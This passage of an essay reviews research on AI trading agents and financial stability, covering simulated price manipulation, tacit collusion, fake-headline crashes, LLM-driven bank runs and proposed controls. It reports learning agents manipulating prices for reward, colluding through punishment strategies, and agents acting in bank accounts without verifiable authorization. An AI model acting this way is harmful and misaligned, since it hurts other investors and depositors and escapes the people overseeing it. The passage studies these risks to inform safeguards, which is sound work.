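At the middle volatility, 500 samples gave an estimate of 0.79 for δ, and trading on such inaccurate estimates turned a small possible gain into a large average loss. The learning program skipped the estimation step, so it needed less data. This matters for deliberate attackers too, because a poor estimate of how the target behaves has so far been one of their main obstacles.

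The program's success was modest. At the middle volatility, its average gain was about 7 percent of the typical variation between rounds, which means it would have made money in about 53 rounds out of 100 if the results follow a bell curve. It had no clear profit at the highest volatility in the table, the only one that Tsaknaki and colleagues based on real share prices. It succeeded only in markets less than a fifth as volatile.

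The setup also guided the program more than the word "discover" suggests. The reward at each step favored trading in one direction, and the simulation forced the program to close its position at the end. When the researchers reversed a sign in the reward, the program learned to trade in the opposite direction.

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026), one large agent practiced for much longer, trading against 20,000 simulated small investors who tended to buy after prices rose. The researchers generated 40 versions of the agent at a time, shifted the next 40 toward the most profitable ones, and repeated this 800 times. The agent learned to push the price up and down in cycles, usually about nine in 2,000 trading days. It earned an average return of 37.7 percent and made money in all 20 test runs. A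 simpler agent with only 162 adjustable numbers did at least as well, so this kind of manipulation does not require advanced AI.

In a simplified version of the market, the price settled at a resting state as long as the agent's capital stayed below about 1.3 percent of the value of all freely traded shares. Above that threshold, the resting state became unstable and the price kept cycling around it. This change is a bifurcation, although it leads to a repeating cycle rather than a new resting state.

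The cycles also depended on the price moving with the square root of the order size, so that an order four times as large moved it only twice as far. They vanished when the price moved in proportion to the order. The word "necessary" in the title is too strong, because the researchers compared only these two rules and other curved responses might also produce cycles. But both studies suggest that manipulation becomes possible when large orders move prices less than proportionally, and many studies of real trades have found that they do.

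Zhou and colleagues' agent was less impressive than its total return suggests. A return of 37.7 percent over roughly eight years is about 4 percent a year, and the agent started with capital equal to a quarter of the freely traded shares. The simplified market also cycled without any small investors, so the agent did not need to exploit them. It traded against a pricing formula that accepted every trade and could not run out of money.

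A 10 percent limit on daily price moves barely reduced the agent's average return, from 37.6 to 36.7 percent, presumably because the cycles were slow. Both studies show that a program can learn to move prices for profit, but neither reports a crash, so they demonstrate only part of what the Bank of England described.

### High profits without an agreement

Learning programs can also harm a market together. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two Q-learning traders were given an asset's value. If both trade cautiously, the price reflects less of that information and both earn more. Either could temporarily gain at the other's expense by trading more aggressively. The traders learned to be cautious even though they could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

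In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the two trading programs learned a strategy close to a threat. If the price moved too sharply, both traded aggressively for about two periods, which hurt both, and then went back to trading cautiously. Their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level, but the extra profit disappeared when the researchers hid the previous price from them.

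In noisier markets, the programs became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive trade earns 12 or loses 4 with equal odds, so it earns 4 on average, and a cautious trade always earns 3. A program that loses 4 on its first aggressive trade may switch to cautious trades and rarely try the better option again. If it earns 12 instead, it will keep making aggressive trades until it learns their true average. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. If both programs have this bias, they trade too cautiously and both earn more than they would without it.

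Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for threats directly. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to be more aggressive for one period, and compared the other trader's behavior in the two markets. In their main trading experiment, the other trader did not react, so the high profits came from the learning bias. That market had no investors who ignored news, so the result is compatible with that of Dou and colleagues, who also found no threats without such investors. The distinction is useful to regulators because a better learning method can remove the bias but might not break up an arrangement that the traders enforce.

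Overly cautious trading makes prices less informative and markets less liquid, according to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). This does not cause a crash by itself, but forced sales do more damage in such markets, so the programs could make a market less resilient as a side effect of seeking profit.

### How far this applies to real markets

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI could either stabilize the financial system or make it riskier, depending partly on the objectives people give it. They expect future crises to be more intense because AI reacts so quickly. According to an abstract for the discussion-paper version, AI also amplifies existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash, and the chance of a crisis depends on how effectively the authorities engage with AI.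 This is good reason to expect AI to worsen a crisis that has already begun, but weaker evidence that an agent would learn to start one.

A major obstacle is that crises are rare. In the earlier example, the agent would have to notice that its behavior had raised the share of stressful days from 1 to 2 percent. To distinguish this from luck with reasonable confidence, it would need about 1,180 days with the behavior and 1,180 without it, or more than nine years of trading in total. Real crises are much rarer than one day in 100, and the market would change while the agent gathered this data. Relatedly, the Bank of England notes that neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data.

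Programs can get around this by practicing in a simulator. Zhou and colleagues' agent went through at least 64 million simulated trading days, about 250,000 years' worth, in four and a half hours. But a program trained in a simulator learns to exploit the simulator's weaknesses, which a real market may not share. The 20,000 simulated small investors followed the same rules throughout and did not adapt when the agent exploited them. Real traders change their strategies, and some would trade against the manipulator once they recognized the pattern.

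Learning in a live market would be slow as well as expensive. The Q-learning traders took about 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period per second during US trading hours, that would be about 3 to 8,500 years.

Causing a crisis would probably also mean losing money before making any, and programs that learn by trial and error can easily miss such strategies. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices against a rival that kept undercutting them. Starting a price war would have paid off in the long run, but none of the models learned to start one because they rarely tried. When the researchers forced price wars into the training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations similar to the forced ones. Leading models are far larger and might explore more cleverly.

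A language model may not need to learn by trial and error. It may have read about the attack on the pound, the flash crash and the theory of bank runs before it makes its first trade. The rarity of crises therefore offers less protection against a language model than against a Q-learning program. Past crises suggest what to look for, though they don't show how close today's market is to its tipping point.

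However, Tran and Yu found that most of the language models that wrote about price wars never started one. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to devise manipulative trades in a simulated market, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They tested only one model with one prompt, and a model from a less careful developer might have agreed. The prompt also described the manipulation openly, whereas the agent in the Bank's scenario has only been told to make a profit.

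Firms also used little fully autonomous AI when the Bank issued its warning. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The most common uses, current or planned, were improving internal processes, detecting fraud, supporting customers and protecting against cyberattacks. Trading firms that used neural networks mostly kept a person involved.

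Since that survey two years ago, brokers have begun letting AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. Most customers' agents have too little money to move a large market, though some could move the price of a thinly traded share or token. In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that autonomous agents could cause a "market meltdown" and might require new rules, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). She was mainly concerned that many agents might react the same way at once, which could happen even if none had learned to cause stress.

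### Whose intent counts

Market-abuse cases often depend on intent. Honest traders cancel orders constantly, but Navinder Sarao's fake orders were a crime because he intended to cancel them from the start. If a program learned to do the same because it raised its reward, its developers may never have wanted that behavior, and a court could learn very little from the program's millions of parameters.

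An AI agent's orders can also look like manipulation when they are not. Nandi and colleagues gave Sonnet 5.5 the legitimate task of offering to buy and sell in a simulated market. Without controls, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Doing this on purpose to create a false impression of activity is illegal, but here the model had placed new orders that matched its own old ones. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced self-trading to 2 of 30 sessions, which suggests carelessness more than a plan.

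Competition law has a similar gap. Dou and colleagues point out that it looks for communication or other evidence of shared intent, and their programs had neither. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. That is a fair complaint about the word "collusion", but other investors lose the same money whatever we call it. Regulators could avoid some of this dispute by using Tran and Yu's test, which measures whether one program punishes another and doesn't require evidence of intent.

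One alternative is to judge conduct by its effects. British and EU civil rules already let regulators act against trading that is likely to give misleading signals, without proving intent. These rules fit learning programs better, but they could also punish honest mistakes and discourage useful trading.

Another approach is to hold people responsible for how they supervise their programs. Britain's accountability rules for senior managers let regulators pursue a named person who failed to take reasonable care. If a firm skipped basic tests or ignored repeated alerts, it would not matter much that nobody intended the manipulation. I think this approach is more promising, because a law based only on intent gives firms a reason not to find out what their programs are doing.

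### Limits on objectives, positions and testing

A firm can reduce the incentive to cause stress by changing what it rewards. If the agent in the earlier example got credit for at most $2 million of profit a day, the gain from one extra stressful day in 100 would fall from $190,000 a day to $10,000. But the agent would also have less reason to trade on stressful days, when markets most need buyers.

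Position limits reduce an agent's ability to move the price. In Zhou and colleagues' simplified market, keeping the agent's capital below 1.3 percent of the freely traded shares would have prevented the sustained cycles. But agents trained with only 1 percent still found profitable strategies, so a limit that prevents the cycles may still leave some reason to manipulate the price.

Firms can also check each order before it reaches the market. Nandi and colleagues tested controls that limited the size and number of orders and blocked trades between an agent's own orders. The controls eliminated all conduct alerts, but Sonnet 5.5 completed about 15 percent less of its legitimate trading. Of the 89 blocked orders, most broke a limit on how many different prices the model could quote at once, and only 9 broke the cap on total order size. A size cap may therefore reduce legitimate trading only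 slightly.

The alerts stopped because all of them had been for self-trading, which the controls made impossible. Their absence did not prove that the agents were behaving well. Automated searches also found trading patterns that broke none of the simulator's conduct rules but profited from moving the price. A detector that learned from examples of normal trading caught all 2,400 tested cases, but it also flagged 15 percent of an honest large trader's sessions. A firm that used it would need people to check for false alarms.

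Tests before release have to include the weaknesses an agent might exploit. Zhou and colleagues' agent would probably have looked harmless in a simulator where prices moved in proportion to orders, because the cycles could not occur there. Testers could build several simulated markets that are easy to destabilize in different ways, let the agent profit from destabilizing them, and see whether it does.

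## When the crowd itself is made of AI agents

Testing one agent, however thoroughly, cannot show what happens when thousands of similar agents react to the same event. If they all read the same false headline and sell the same share within a few minutes, the price may collapse even if none of them is trying to cause a crash.

### Why similar agents can be easier to push

Suppose 400 people own shares in a company, and each has a 10 percent chance of selling after reading a rumor. If they decide independently, about 40 sell, and more than 60 almost never do. Suppose instead that they use 400 AI agents that run on one model and always give the same answer. Then all 400 sell one time in ten, and otherwise nobody does. The average is still 40, but only the agents are likely to cause a mass sell-off. An attacker who can use the same model may not need to rely on luck, because they can find out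 beforehand how it reacts.

Real agents are not perfect copies of one another, but their errors can be highly correlated. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so this result implies a ρ of about 0.68. At that correlation, adding more forecasters would hardly help, because even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

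Using models from several companies may help less than we hope. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites research suggesting that larger models come to represent the world in similar ways, and so make similar mistakes. In a market, these mistakes can compound, because each agent's trades change the price the others see.

Similarity can also make a crowd harder to tip. In Granovetter's riot, the first crowd was fragile because its members' thresholds rose one step at a time, so each person who joined triggered the next. If all 100 people had a threshold of 20, one person breaking a window would draw in nobody, but 20 would draw in everyone else at once. A crowd of identical agents may therefore resist a small push that has to spread from one member to the next. It is most exposed to a signal that reaches all its members directly, such as a headline.

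### One fake headline

Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 300 shares and showed it 108 market situations, three times each. The situations differed in the stock, the latest price change, and whether the position was already losing money. Half included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

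DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just dropped 6 percent and its position was losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in falling markets too, but it often bought if its position was new.

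The researchers also replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold everything after the fake Emulex press release. After the hacked Associated Press tweet about explosions at the White House, Luna almost always held its shares, usually because the news was unconfirmed. Gemini sold only 28 percent of the time when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies identified the tweet as the 2013 hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold 96 percent of the time. A model can therefore seem skeptical just because it recognizes a famous hoax, so a developer who tests agents only on famous hoaxes will overestimate how well they handle new ones.

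#### From decisions to a crash

The simulated market trades one stock, with a true value of $100, for an hour. Some traders know the true value and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below it. If others sell 200 shares a second, the price settles about $2.50 below $100, where the informed traders buy as fast as the others sell. The size of the fall depends mainly on how fast traders sell, not on how much they sell in total.

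This rule works well for the two price shocks in the study. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowered the price by 2.6 percent. One that sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second, lowered it by 9.2 percent, about as much as the flash crash of 2010.

Each simulated agent owned 300 shares and followed the buying and selling habits of one of the three models. It made a decision every four minutes because a popular open-source trading system took about that long. Together, 400 agents owned 120,000 shares, as many as the slower selling program, but could sell them all in four minutes. By the simple rule, this would lower the price by about $6. In the simulation, the price fell by an average of 9.6 percent, because the agents' orders arrived in clusters and the price became more sensitive to sales as it grew more volatile.

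Wang and Saxena ran the market 50 times for each number of agents. These are the results with DeepSeek's habits after the fake report, and the other two models came within 8 percentage points:

| Number of agents | Shares they owned | Runs in which the price fell at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 100% |
| 400 | 120,000 | 100% |

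In such crashes, the price recovered within minutes, as Emulex's shares did that afternoon, so the market stayed in its basin of attraction. The agents' owners still lost an average of 5.2 percent of their holdings in the runs with 400 agents. An attacker who had bet against the share could have profited from the crash without hacking any agents.

The agents in these runs mostly reacted to the headline and not to each other. A reinforcing loop appeared when there was no headline and prices began to fall for another reason. DeepSeek's agents sold because the price was falling, which made it fall further. With 400 of them in the market, the 9.2 percent crash deepened to 17.3 percent. The crash reached 10.8 percent with 400 Gemini agents and stayed at 9.2 percent with Luna's, which ignored prices.

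### What stopped the simulated crashes

None of the 15 published trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed could halt trading without first asking the language model. They therefore added controls outside the model and compared them with Limit Up-Limit Down, the American rule that pauses trading in a single share. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | After the fake headline | In the crash that began elsewhere |
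|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| A second source must confirm news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents took four minutes to sell, so the average fell along with the price. In the crash that began elsewhere, which was slightly faster, the rule paused trading about twice per run and prevented more than half of the extra fall that the agents caused.

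The automatic freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price dropped unusually far within a minute. In this market, that meant a fall of roughly 0.2 percent, so the freeze began long before a 5 percent limit could take effect. The drawback is false alarms, which 400 Gemini agents set off 2.4 times on average in a calm hour. Real prices jump suddenly more often than the simulated ones, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice.

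The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent. The researchers also tried making the agents sell at that point, as a stop order does to protect an investor from further losses. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, had already named simultaneous stop-loss sales as a plausible danger.

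Requiring agents to confirm the headline with a second source worked perfectly, but only because the simulated check never failed. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, as could happen if one outlet copied another, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs. The requirement also did nothing to stop agents that sell in response to prices.

Blocking sales could hurt investors if the bad news is true. The researchers tested this with a real 8 percent drop in the share's value. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limit, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. But these results are averages. Whoever sells first still gets the best price, so a firm might be tempted to leave out the controls and hope that its rivals use them.

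### How realistic the crash is

Each agent sold its whole position in one order. A careful broker's software might split the sale into smaller orders. With 200 agents, the market crashed after the headline in about nine runs in ten when each agent sold all at once, but in none when each sold in four parts over four minutes. With 400 agents, the market still crashed in every run, even with the sales split.

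Timing mattered even more. In the main experiment, all the agents took four minutes to decide. When each had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, though 600 did so in 97 percent. This version is probably closer to reality, since real agents run on different software, and it takes about three times as many agents to cause a crash. Even when all the agents decided every minute, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the 9.2 percent crash to 35.9 percent.

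Mixing the three models barely protected the market from the headline, because all three usually sold. Giving the agents different instructions worked better. When the researchers told them to act for five types of investor, such as a retiree or a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4 percent of runs instead of about 92 percent. But with 400 agents, the market again crashed in every run.

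The simulation is least reliable as a guide to how many agents it would take in a real market. The simulated share's price was about as easy to move as a thinly traded stock's, and the number of agents needed rose in proportion to the market's depth. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents would be enough in a market five times as deep. That is about 1 percent of the more than 150,000 Robinhood accounts in which customers let AI agents trade by September 2026. But each of the 1,500 would have to own $30,000 of the same share, and all of them would have to act on the same model's decisions. If they owned $3,000 each, it would take at least 15,000 agents, or about a tenth of those accounts.

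The results could be too mild because the other simulated traders always know that the share is worth $100 and never run out of money, whereas real buyers might stay away until they knew whether the report was false. The results could also be too alarming because, in the simulation, the company cannot deny the report and no fast-moving traders arrive to buy the underpriced shares. The study is good evidence that agents could crash a small company's shares for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence that they could bring down a whole stock market.

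### Depositors played by a language model

In a bank run, agents would decide whether to withdraw instead of whether to sell. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated three banks based on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and a healthy regional bank. Each had 50 depositors, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old language model, made their decisions. For each depositor in each round, the model received the bank's condition, the share of depositors who had just withdrawn, and posts from that depositor's contacts. It then chose to withdraw or stay and could write a post.

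In the study's only reported full run with the language model, 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5 percent of insured ones. SVB failed first and First Republic followed, while the regional bank survived. The three banks lost only 30, 40 and 6 percent of their deposits, less than the withdrawal rates would suggest, presumably because the simulation caps how much a bank pays out in each round and discards the remaining requests.

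Rajan and Ruaño calibrated the simulation with data from March 2023. They took the share of uninsured deposits at SVB and First Republic from official reports, and assumed 40 percent for the regional bank. They used Twitter data to measure how much attention a few accounts attracted and how strongly talk about SVB spread to other banks. About a fifth as much of this talk spread to the regional bank as to First Republic. They set SVB to fail once it lost 25 percent of its deposits, because the real bank lost about that much in a day.

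They also compared the language model with people in a laboratory bank run. Like the people, it moved toward the safer bank as the danger grew, but its choices varied less. The lower variation matters because a run may start with a few unusually nervous depositors, as a riot does with a few people who have low thresholds for joining in.

The order in which the banks failed is weak evidence that the simulation is right, since the researchers scripted part of SVB's decline in advance. They also partly built in the effect of being uninsured. One of their prompts told depositors that they were uninsured and would probably lose most or all of their money if the bank failed, then listed reasons to withdraw. The main patterns remained when a simple formula replaced the language model, so they seem to come mostly from the rules for the banks and the network, not from anything special about language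 models.

The network results are more informative. When shared depositors were the only connection between First Republic and SVB, First Republic failed in 20 percent of simulations. Adding links between depositors raised this to 65 percent, and adding the spread of worry about SVB raised it to 85 percent. First Republic tipped into failure when the strength of that last effect passed about 0.10. The estimate from Twitter data was 0.30.

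Rajan and Ruaño used the model to simulate people, but their results could also roughly show how AI agents would behave if customers let them manage their savings. In that case, the most worrying result may be that 34.5 percent of insured depositors withdrew, because insurance is supposed to remove the reason to run. But the model was asked to imitate a depositor, and an agent instructed to protect a customer's money might behave differently.

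### When agents settle on a convention

Agents that interact repeatedly can also develop shared habits, which a committed minority might overturn. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They had 24 copies of a language model play a version of Centola's naming game, with ten single letters as the names and points instead of money. Each agent's memory covered its last five meetings, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

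The researchers repeated this with four models, and every group settled on a single name. With three of the models, this took no more than 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

Some names won more often than others, even when the agents showed no preference at the start. The preference appeared as they reacted to their first few meetings. In one version with two names, M and Q, agents with a certain history of failed meetings chose M 85 percent of the time, but when the names in that history were swapped, agents chose Q only 45 percent of the time. A developer who tested a single agent with no history would have missed this preference.

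The researchers then added a committed minority that always used the losing name. As in Centola's human groups, the minority prevailed only if it was large enough. It had to be larger to overturn a name that the agents tended to favor, and the size needed varied widely between models. An attacker would need fewer planted agents to push a group in a direction it already leaned.

Critics objected that the models may have been trained on accounts of such experiments and repeated the known result. *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025) answers that the groups favored particular names even when individual agents did not. This is a good reply, because memory of earlier studies could explain why the groups reached agreement, but hardly which letter they chose. It is harder to tell whether the result applies to choices that matter, since the letters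 meant nothing. All four models are also now old.

### Could agents empty a bank in minutes?

US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned about bank runs driven by AI agents in a speech in Milan on November 16 (Barr, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that agents might notice better interest rates or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) adds that this could shorten a run to minutes. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) had already suggested that such tools could make runs much more frequent.

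In the model of bank runs, the less a depositor gains by staying, the smaller the risk of a run needed to justify leaving. An AI agent that can bring the money back tomorrow gives up only a day's interest. At 4 percent a year, that is about 0.011 percent of the deposit, so the agent should leave if the chance of a run that day is above roughly 1 in 7,000. If another bank pays the same interest, the agent gives up nothing. When leaving sacrifices so little, a few words in a news story could justify it.

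This calculation does not apply to fully insured deposits. Most customers also don't have an agent that can empty their account. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make AI agents unlikely to move all consumers' deposits elsewhere soon.

Customers' slowness to move their money helps protect a bank, but an AI agent with control of their accounts does not put off a transfer until the weekend. The risk therefore depends on how much money agents control. If they managed 5 percent of a bank's deposits and withdrew all of it in ten minutes, the bank would lose a far smaller share than the quarter of deposits that SVB lost in a day. Other customers might panic at the news, but the agents' withdrawals alone would probably not cause the bank to fail. A few companies with large uninsured balances could be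 more dangerous than a million insured households.

Barr also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorization. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that a login might come from the customer's own agent, and the bank has to decide whether to trust it. These reports show that agents are already reaching bank accounts, but not that they move deposits together when a bank is in trouble. For now, the skeptics have the better case about ordinary households. Barr's warning is more convincing for businesses with uninsured deposits, and it will become more convincing for everyone if customers give agents more freedom.

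### Proposed safeguards and what researchers have tested

The detailed simulation results above cover only the freeze, the loss limit and the second-source check. Similar controls already exist for conventional trading programs. Wang and Saxena note that American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and that firms using trading algorithms in the EU must have a kill switch. But an agent selling shares its customer already owns would not normally exceed a credit limit, so the American rule might not stop a rush to sell after a fake headline.

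In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading market-wide if AI models go wrong. Ordinary market-wide halts have a long record, but a switch for AI trading alone would require exchanges to know which orders came from AI. Agents might also learn to sell before the switch took effect, as people may before a trading halt. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents did not know a freeze was possible, so their experiment could not reveal this problem.

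Breeden also suggested building public goals into agents' objectives. For example, an agent might have instructions not to make a crash worse. This could help if every firm did it, but customers might prefer an agent that gets their own money out first. She did not report a test of the idea.

Breeden said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, so there is time to study the danger before it becomes common. In April, the Bank of England said it was running tests on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulated market described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

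BIS's *Project Logos* will compare language models that manage investments with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the models act alike, and whether this gets worse under stress. The project's poster also lists ways of changing the agents' behavior as a topic to explore. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had announced no findings, so it does not yet support any particular safeguard.

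For bank accounts, Barr called for checks that the customer has explicitly agreed to each action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values. Neither report of his speech mentions a test of these measures. Checking for consent to each action would be hard to combine with agents that act freely, and Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

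Requiring consent only for large transfers might be a workable compromise. A run could then move only as fast as customers approved the requests. But the requests could also spread the panic, because thousands of people would learn at once that their agents were asking to withdraw their money.
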